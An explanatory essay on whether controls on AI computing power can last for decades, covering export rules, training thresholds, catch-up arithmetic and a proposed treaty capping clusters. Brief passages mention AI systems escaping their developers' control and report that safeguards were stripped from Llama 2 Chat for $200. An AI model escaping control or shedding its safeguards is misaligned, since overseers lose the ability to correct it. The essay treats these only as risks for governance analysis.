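# Falling hardware costs and whether controls on AI computing power can last for decades

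## Compute controls and the test of whether they can last

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. Running the finished model, called inference, produces the answers that users see. Both consist of arithmetic, which the large AI companies do on accelerators, chips built to perform many multiplications and additions at once. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A compute control is any rule that limits or monitors access to these chips, the data centres that house them, or the large training runs they make possible.

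The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments now impose requirements on models trained with more than a specified amount of compute. These measures depend on capable hardware being scarce, but hardware gets cheaper and owners resell old chips. If transformative AI (AI that changes economies and societies as deeply as industrialisation did) took another twenty or thirty years to arrive, the controls would have to keep working as hardware costs fell throughout that time, and it is far from obvious that they could.

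### Why governments reach for the hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost, and a government that bans a piece of code will struggle to find out who still uses it. A chip, by contrast, exists in one place at a time. Its owner can refuse access to it, and inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. A cluster of thousands of chips also needs enough electricity and cooling to be easy to notice.

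Few firms can make advanced AI chips or the equipment and memory they depend on. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest features on silicon, and Taiwan's TSMC uses those machines to fabricate nearly all leading-edge AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, three more companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator and feeds it data. A government with influence over these few firms can therefore affect the world's supply of AI chips.

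Cost further limits who can run a frontier project, meaning one that aims to build the most capable AI systems of its day. Nvidia's H100, the standard reference chip, sold for about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a frontier project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of comparable chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes one machine with 200,000 chips, which would cost $6.8 billion at the H100's launch price, not counting the building. The same study found that about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15% was in China.

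The case has weaknesses, several of which Sastry and colleagues concede. A single copy of a trained model runs on far less hardware than its training took, so hardware rules do little against small-scale use once someone has published or stolen the model. They also accept that the current concentration of suppliers could change. And chips can be smuggled even though they are countable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of compute into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total compute.

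### How regulators count compute

An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. People use "compute" to mean either the total number of operations a training run uses or the speed at which a chip performs them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. The distinction matters because some laws cap the total and others cap the speed, and the two kinds of cap hold up differently as time passes. A slow machine can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

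US export rules measure the speed of a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 times 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The multiplication stops a manufacturer from gaining or losing much by quoting shorter numbers, since a chip that halves the length of its numbers roughly doubles its speed. Where the products differ, exporters must use the highest, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to the October 2023 rules. Regulators can also add TPP up across chips. Under a licence exception of early 2025, BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, an exporter could ship up to 26.9 million TPP to one buyer in a calendar year,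 which is about 1,700 H100s. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

Analysts prefer to measure stocks of mixed chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By this count, the world's cumulative stock had passed 15 million when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* appeared. The unit is convenient but a little crude, because it measures peak speed and ignores how well memory and networking keep the chip busy. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold, so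 a rule written in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in that capacity.

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. An H100 at $34,000 gives about 29 billion 16-bit operations per second per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has doubled roughly every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s. Over decades, this quantity matters most because it determines how much computing power a buyer with a modest budget can own.

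### What each kind of control rests on

Controls on chip exports are based on numbers from a specification sheet, chiefly total processing performance (TPP). The October 2023 rules added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, and treated chips marketed for data centres more strictly than chips for gaming. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth. Regulators treated gaming chips differently because they did not want to police sales of graphics cards to consumers, but this is where such rules are weakest, because a fast enough graphics card can be used as an AI chip.

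Controls on chipmaking equipment restrict machines that are hard to smuggle. An EUV machine weighs 165 tons, only one company makes it, and specialists have to install it. Cheaper chips don't make it any easier to smuggle. These controls would fail if someone built a rival machine or found a way to make good chips without EUV.

Rules on large training runs apply above a set number of operations, where a developer must report the run, test the model or watch for incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, contained the first such threshold. The European Union's AI Act also has one, as did California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed. The bill would have treated any covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a new model. Performing that many operations in 100 days would take about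 3,500 H100s at full rated speed, and more in practice because real chips run well below that speed. That is a lot of computing today, but a fixed threshold gives less protection every year because hardware gets cheaper and better algorithms need fewer operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends pairing any threshold with a procedure for updating it.

Checks on cloud customers exist because a company that cannot import a chip may still rent one abroad, a gap that CSET noted in the 2023 rules. Under the January 2026 revision, an exporter who wants BIS to review a sale to China case by case must list the remote users in certain countries, and the buyer must screen its customers. These checks assume that serious work happens in large data centres with a known operator and identifiable customers, so they do not cover hardware that users keep at home.

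Treaty caps on computing power are still only proposals. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, and physical limits on the connections between chips so that nobody could connect more than a set number into one machine. Such a treaty would depend on an accurate count of chips and of how many work together. Its weak point would be chips that were never counted, or that its drafters thought were not powerful enough to include.

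### The two-bound test

A common way to judge such controls is to compare two levels of performance. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart devised this method for US controls on supercomputer exports.

The lower bound of controllability is the level below which hardware is too common, too small or too easily combined for anyone to control. Besides price, Goodman and colleagues considered how many units manufacturers sell, how many firms make them, how many channels they pass through, how readily a buyer can add more processors and what the target country's own industry can build. Export rules cannot stop a country from getting machines of a given speed if it can build them without imports, however rare they are elsewhere.

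A viable threshold can be no higher than the lowest performance that suffices for the use the control is meant to prevent. That performance depends on how long the user can wait. A code-breaker who needs an answer within 24 hours needs a faster machine than one who can wait a month, and a training run that would take forty years on the available hardware is, for most purposes, impossible.

A control is viable only while the upper bound lies above the lower one, so that regulators can set their threshold between them. A threshold below the lower bound covers hardware that anyone can get and burdens honest sellers for no benefit. A threshold above the upper bound lets the feared use go ahead on legal machines. Once the bounds have crossed, no threshold can avoid both problems.

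Both bounds can be plotted as lines on a chart of performance against time. In a hypothetical case, the dangerous use needs 1,000 times the performance of the best uncontrollable hardware, roughly the difference between a supercomputer with 200,000 chips and 200 of the same chips. The requirement stays fixed in this case, while uncontrollable hardware improves as fast as price-performance has, doubling every 2.5 years.

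| Years from now | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 10 | 16 | 1,000 | 63 |
| 15 | 64 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 20 | 256 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 25 | 1,024 | 1,000 | just under 1 |

The lines meet just before year 25. A control that looked comfortable for a decade has almost no room left in its third.

Assuming a flat upper line favors the controls, because the requirement for a fixed task tends to fall as programmers find better methods. If the bounds start a factor of G apart, and the lower one doubles every a years while the upper one halves every b years, they meet after log₂G ÷ (1/a + 1/b) years. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. With that value for b, the thousandfold gap closes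 in under six years. Nobody knows whether algorithms could improve at that pace for long, and the pace may depend on experiments that only large clusters can run. Still, the time until the bounds meet depends more on the choice of b than on almost anything about chips.

The upper line rises with the frontier if the aim is to keep a rival from matching the best systems in the world. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. Against a lower bound that doubles every 2.5 years, the gap would double about every 13 months. The cost of those machines also doubled every year, so the gap widens only while someone keeps paying the rising cost. Much of the disagreement over whether compute controls can last comes from people having different upper lines in mind. Those who want to prevent a particular capability, such as help in designing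 a pathogen, see the gap closing, while those who care about who leads see it widening.

Controls could also weaken if buyers stop needing powerful individual machines. Goodman and colleagues foresaw a computer industry that sold uncontrollable building blocks, which customers could combine into powerful configurations. The lower bound would then jump toward the top of the market even if no single chip improved. For AI, that depends on whether ordinary chips can exchange data fast enough to work as one.

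### Decades as a supposition

Most prominent forecasters no longer think advanced AI is decades away. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. That same month, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a more than 50% chance of a minimal form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the range of human cognitive abilities) before 2028. In March, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had said that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

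Some researchers still defend longer timelines, though fewer than before. In 2025 Ege Erdil did so in an Epoch AI essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects on the economy would unfold over decades because institutions adopt new technology slowly. In July 2026 Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, still described industry opinion as ranging from 2028 to 15, 20 or even 25 years away. Wiblin's own timeline had shortened by about a year but still included a real chance of slower progress into the mid-2030s. Among the reasons were that skill at coding may not carry over to messy work such as running a shop, and that growth in compute could slow. By 2030 the AI industry is on track to use a huge fraction of all the chips and memory that factories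 make, after which it can no longer grow by taking supply from phones and games consoles. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress could slow.

A wait of decades is an assumption, and a minority view at the end of 2026. It still deserves attention, partly because forecasts in this field have swung within months and partly because governments could cause such a wait themselves. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind want a coordinated pause to be possible, and that more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a call for tools to manage the speed of development.

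The test would be harder for a pause that had to last for decades. Such a pause would aim to stop anyone from building a particular kind of system, so it would freeze the frontier, and the upper bound could not rise with it. Instead, the upper bound would fall each time someone found an algorithmic improvement using permitted hardware. The lower bound would keep rising as long as factories kept selling better chips for other uses.

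## The view that cheaper computing will undo the controls

People who expect compute controls to fail argue that training an AI system to any given level of ability gets cheaper each year, so eventually more people and organisations will be able to afford it than a government can watch. A control meant to keep them from getting that ability would then no longer work, even if it were still law.

Advocates of compute controls accept much of this view. Sastry and colleagues list three conditions that make the controls more effective: a given capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They write that long-run trends are slowly weakening all three. Better algorithms need fewer operations, better chips make each operation cheaper, and training methods that need less communication could let a developer split one training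 run among several smaller sites. They add that it is unclear how long these trends will continue.

### The access effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the argument into a simple model. Hardware converts dollars into operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance, so improvements in the two multiply. If price-performance doubles over two years while algorithms become nine times as efficient, a dollar spent on training goes eighteen times as far. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less and less, and more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. (The same progress also helps the biggest spenders build better systems, which is why others think controls on the frontier can last.)

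In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give an example with three actors whose budgets never change: a frontier company, a smaller firm and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the frontier company becomes able to, then the smaller firm, and finally the individual. Heim and Pilz point out that the frontier company cannot prevent this by keeping its model secret, because the others train their own.

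Training costs have fallen this way before. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, acquiring the capability becomes worthwhile for actors who gain less from it, so the number of actors a government has to restrain keeps growing.

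### How long a follower would need

Suppose a follower has one thousandth of the leader's budget and wants to match the system the leader has today. Its money has to go 1,000 times as far, which takes about ten doublings. If only hardware improves, and price-performance doubles every two years, the follower waits 20 years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, they add about 1.6 doublings a year to the 0.5 from hardware, and the wait drops to just under five years. Over that time, algorithms contribute a factor of about 200 and hardware a factor of only about 5.

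The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analyzed 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months). Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. It found a median saving of about tenfold a year, but from so few cases that it describes the method as quite unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, estimated about sixtyfold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Epoch AI's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 given in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

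These averages may overstate how much small followers gain from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gain came from two changes, the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. The benefit of the transformer grows with the size of the training run. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only twentyfold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware that doubles every two years. But an H100 at full speed performs 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds, so nobody trains a dangerous model on that scale. A follower limited to a thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation run would have 10²³ operations, and Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2.2-fold a year at that size, though this figure is extrapolated from small experiments across five orders of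 magnitude.

The table shows the wait under each assumption, with hardware doubling every two years throughout.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Years until a dollar goes 1,000 times as far |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hardware alone | 20 |
| 1.35× | Very small training runs | 11 |
| 2.2× | Runs of about 10²³ operations | 6 |
| 3× | Epoch AI's older estimate, rounded | 5 |
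| 10× | Epoch AI's current best guess | 2.6 |
| 50× | Top of the current interval | 1.6 |

Over decades, the disagreement about algorithms hardly matters, because better hardware alone would be enough to close the gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would close in about 17 years, compared with 25 at the slower long-run rate. Even if a treaty banned research on better algorithms and every researcher obeyed it, the follower would still close the gap within a generation as long as factories kept selling better chips.

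But a thousandth of the leader's budget is still a lot of money. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A thousandth of that is 1,500 H100s, which would cost about $50 million at the chip's launch price. A company or a government agency could raise that much, but a private person could not. Someone who can afford only one H100 is more than twenty doublings behind Colossus 2, and would need about 41 years to match its present capability if only hardware improved, or ten if algorithms also improved threefold a year. The number of capable actors could therefore grow for a long time before it included ordinary individuals, and a government can probably monitor a few hundred companies.

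### Why critics think moving the threshold won't help

As efficiency improves, regulators can lower the threshold, which is the number of operations they allow. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, explains that regulators then also have to find ever smaller clusters, because the forbidden run fits on fewer chips. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, identifies the detection of hidden computing capacity as the part of enforcement most likely to fail when the threshold falls. Existing detection methods already struggle with small facilities.

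Some thresholds are already low. Sastry and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but at 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data, because such models might help someone design a weapon. About 40 H100s running at full rated speed would perform 10²³ operations in a month. If the performance available at a given price doubled every two years, then after ten years one or two chips, each priced like an H100, could do the same.

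Other critics object to measuring training compute at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Sara Hooker calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Lowering the threshold for new training runs would not catch either practice. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined low-compute models that people had used or could use to cause harm, and found that all of them fell below the EU's compute threshold and could run on hardware not subject to export controls.

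The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues against relying mainly on nonproliferation for more than a couple of years, because the cost of reproducing a known capability falls so fast. Lewis, in *H200*, points to a similar problem with the supercomputer controls of the 1990s, when regulators had to keep raising the thresholds to keep up with the market.

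Regulators could instead try to slow algorithmic progress, which does the most to weaken the controls in the short run. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight limits on compute would slow this progress dramatically, and that such limits would need support from other measures, such as legal frameworks. Barnett would restrict some research directly, but admits that verifying this across borders would be hard. Neither compute limits nor research restrictions would stop the cost of hardware from falling.

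### Whether the dangerous level stays fixed

The argument assumes that danger begins at a fixed level of ability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out when a developer on a fixed budget catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the leader's effective compute (its compute multiplied by the gains in efficiency) grows faster. If performance has a ceiling, both approach it and the performance gap shrinks toward zero. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by about 3% between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations.

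In chess, a cheap phone can now beat any human champion, so extra computing power adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. But it can still decide a match between two chess programs.

A follower can become dangerous without catching the leader, though. Some harms become possible at a fixed level of capability, and steady growth will get a follower to that level whether or not performance has a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues put guiding a novice through key steps toward a biological weapon in this group, along with automating a phishing campaign. They describe compute controls on such capabilities as a delay rather than a permanent limit. Other harms depend on being ahead of someone. The number of targets an attacker can hit, or how well the attack adapts to an active defender, may have no fixed level that is enough.

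Defenders can also raise the level of capability an attacker needs. A model that finds software flaws is less useful to an attacker once a stronger model has found and fixed them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recommend such preparation because limiting who has a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Preparation works less well in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. The assumption of a fixed danger level is therefore more convincing for pathogens than for hacking, and a lapse in control could do the most harm with pathogens.

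### Whether affordable compute is enough

Before developers pay for a final training run, they have to pay for experiments to find out what works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final runs. The catch-up arithmetic therefore gives the right waiting time only if the follower's whole budget, including experiments, is a thousandth of the leader's, or if the follower can copy methods that others have already tested. The same essay concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully make up for the shortfall at the frontier.

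That conclusion applies to matching the newest capabilities, which keep advancing. Matching a capability from several years ago is easier. Researchers take what they know to new employers, and a published success shows others that the result is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers had their own within months.

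Secrecy makes it slower for followers to catch up. OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost none of those details for GPT-4 in 2023. Fogelson and colleagues accept that a follower may get only some of the leader's improvements. They conclude that it still catches up in the long run on measures with an upper limit, as long as some progress is shared.

Data may be a more serious obstacle. *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the measured gain in efficiency to better data, including text that stronger models generated. Training on such text gives a weaker developer some of a stronger one's ability, and Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces the compute needed several-fold. If the leaders stopped selling access to their best models, followers would lose that saving. A shortage of researchers who can advance the frontier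 could also hold followers back. But Barnett warns that restrictions on researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

All of this applies only if the follower has to train a model. Many do not, because some developers publish their models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces, and anyone can download and run them. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The safeguards built into such models are cheap to remove. Researchers stripped them from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU. Barnett estimates that a few GPUs are enough to run a frontier model, so if a dangerous one leaked, the follower could run it that day instead of waiting twenty years.

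## The view that controls on the largest developers will last

Cheaper computing also helps the companies that already spend the most. While a small developer works toward last year's best system, the largest ones use the same progress in chips and algorithms to build a better one. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, and because of it some people think controls on the largest developers can last. If new capabilities keep appearing first at a few very large companies, a government can learn about them there and act before they spread.

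### The performance effect

The model behind the performance effect is p = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware turns i dollars into f_h(i) operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance p. Both functions rise over time, so a given sum buys anyone more performance each year.

Pilz and colleagues do not specify the shape of the curves. This illustration assumes that a model's score is log₁₀(dollars × efficiency), so each extra point requires multiplying their product by ten. Efficiency starts at 1 and grows tenfold every two years. A small developer spends $1 million on each model and a large one spends $1 billion. In the last column, the large developer's spending also grows tenfold every four years.

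| Year | Small developer | Large developer, fixed budget | Large developer, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 | 13.5 |

The small developer reaches the large one's original score in year 6, but by then the large one scores 12 or above. If a dangerous capability, X, needs a score of 9 and a more dangerous one, Y, needs 12, then the large developer already has Y when the small one gets X.

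The leading developers' training budgets have grown quickly. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, over twenty times the figure for GPT-3 three years earlier. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted that rising costs might leave only a few developers at the frontier. It also calculated that the cost of reaching any given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. The two predictions are compatible, because the cost of building the most capable system can rise while the cost of matching an older one falls.

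However, dangerous capabilities may not always appear first in the largest developers' models. DeepMind's AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A laboratory that no frontier rule covers could therefore train a dangerous specialised biological model.

### Who holds the compute

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and Epoch AI found that their share had fallen over time.

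Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, so a regulator could monitor either the few companies that train frontier models or the few that own the machines. Rules on the owners would cover more of the world's compute.

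Even if a few owners hold a large share of the world's compute, others can still have a lot. Barnett warns that enough untracked chips for a large training run could defeat a system of restraint even if most chips were easy to track. The world's stock had already passed 15 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, and 5% of that is 750,000. About 12,000 H100s running at full rated speed for 100 days could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a buyer with a constant share of new chips gets about 2.5 times as much capacity each year.

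### The time before a capability spreads

Heim and Pilz use "critical period" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to many other groups. By the same arithmetic as before, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget needs about 19 months to match what the leader has now, if computing power per dollar doubles every two years and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, the follower needs about 10 months. A leader that keeps raising its budget gets a longer critical period for its later discoveries, but not for those it has already made.

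Recent gaps between the leading developers and others have been short. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In 2024, CNAS expected developers without access to better hardware to trail by two to three years. Smuggled chips and training on the leaders' outputs may partly explain why the gap is shorter than CNAS expected.

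Heim and Pilz want governments to require the largest developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, report worrying results and protect the models from theft. Pilz and colleagues add that developers should give model weights only to responsible researchers, since publishing them ends the critical period at once. A government with early warning could restrict access to other inputs to an attack, for instance by having DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. The leading developers could also use their stronger models for defence. If a capability favours attackers too heavily, Heim and Pilz want governments to delay its spread by limiting access to compute.

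Most of this approach requires rules for only a few companies. It can work even if every capability eventually spreads, provided that governments and defenders make good use of the months before that happens.

### Whether more compute keeps paying

A bigger budget helps little once performance nears a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending barely improves them. General-purpose AI shows no such ceiling yet. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studied AI agents' time horizon, the length of software tasks they complete half the time, which had doubled every seven months since 2019. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. If compute grew at half its previous rate, the time horizon would also grow at half its previous rate.

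Progress has since sped up. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Under the model, compute would have had to grow at nearly twice its earlier exponential rate to cause this, but the world's supply of new AI computing capacity shows no such jump. One likely reason for the faster progress is that AI systems now do part of the research, a feedback loop that the model largely leaves out. This helps the leaders, who have the best models and the most compute to run them on. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that automated researchers could widen the leaders' advantage in this way.

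Budgets matter more over decades, because spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. CNAS thought that growth in training compute might slow in the 2030s. The large developer's lead would then stop widening but would not shrink, which would move the developer from the last column of the table to the middle one.

### Whether being ahead makes anyone safer

A lead is valuable in itself when the aim is to beat a competitor. Pilz and colleagues cite algorithmic trading, where a tiny speed advantage can decide who profits, and litigation, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. A government that mainly wants its own companies or armed forces to stay ahead can be satisfied with controls that preserve that lead, even as rivals' systems improve every year.

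The situation is different if danger begins at an absolute level of capability, as it does with help in making pathogens or with systems that escape their developers' control. In the second case, a lead may not even help with defence, since leaders could hardly rely on their strongest models if they could not control them. Pilz and colleagues also point out that careful leaders might slow down to work on safety, which would narrow the gap. Even if the leaders decided that a certain kind of system was too dangerous to build, the ability to build it would still spread.

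The leading developers have an advantage in defence because they have better models and can run many more copies of them, which would help even near a performance ceiling. But an automated defender needs access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a human, and protecting people from AI manipulation might mean reading their private messages. The advantage is also smallest against well-funded opponents such as authoritarian states, whose models would be closest to the leaders' own.

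Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that attackers may have a period of advantage even where defence eventually wins. AI might one day help to secure all critical computer systems, but models able to attack those systems will probably exist before that work is finished. A six-month lead is enough to patch a widely used program whose maker acts quickly, but is unlikely to be enough to secure old industrial equipment that operators rarely update. Defence therefore keeps pace in some fields and not in others, and a control that gives defenders only a few extra months works best where they can secure systems in that time.

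### What happens when the frontier stops

So far the leaders have been free to keep improving. A long pause, or a treaty that caps training, would end the performance effect for every developer that obeyed it, while the access effect would continue. In the table, if the large developer stopped at 9, the small one would match it in year 6, and nobody would lawfully have a stronger system to defend with.

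This is the hardest case for the view that controls on the largest developers will last, and Pilz and colleagues concede much of the problem. They expect a pause among developers to work only while few developers can reach the dangerous level. A longer pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they doubt that even these measures would give full control.

The estimated times for others to catch up are short. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that halted.

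Hardware that accumulates during a pause also makes restarting faster. In Gan's model, a laboratory's compute quadruples every year, so a laboratory that waits a year can then follow its original path of progress using one eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan treats this as an advantage because the laboratory can spend the rest on safety research. Under a treaty, the extra hardware would also help a country that decided to cheat, which would need a smaller share of its chips to catch up with where it would have been.

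### Caps that fall over time

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have proposed a detailed agreement that attempts to deal with this problem. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if necessary. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Under optimistic assumptions about how efficiently they run, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

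The cap is deliberately below what the most advanced models already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the cap would allow. The low cap is meant to leave some margin because, as MIRI explains, nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and algorithms would keep improving before governments could bring an agreement into force.

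But the margin would soon disappear if research continued. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to their limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Its last column shows the separate problem of falling hardware prices, giving what the same 16 would cost if algorithms stopped improving but price-performance kept doubling every 2.5 years.

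| Years into the agreement | Cluster to watch if algorithms improve (H100-equivalents) | Cost of 16 H100-equivalents if only hardware improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | $500,000 |
| 2.5 | 1 | $250,000 |
| 5 | 0.07 | $125,000 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | $31,000 |
| 20 | practically zero | $2,000 |

If algorithms kept improving, the treaty would have to cover single chips within three years and ordinary computers soon after. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. If hardware improved but algorithms did not, the danger level would stay the same, but after twenty years a household could afford a cluster at the legal limit. Slow memory and connections might keep home hardware behind for a while, though a rule meant to spare hobbyists would eventually apply to them.

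Inspectors would struggle to find small clusters from the first day. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty below 100. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

The agreement would let its technical body lower the thresholds. In an emergency the body's director could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The two governments would therefore have to keep agreeing, perhaps for decades, to rules that covered more and more people's hardware.

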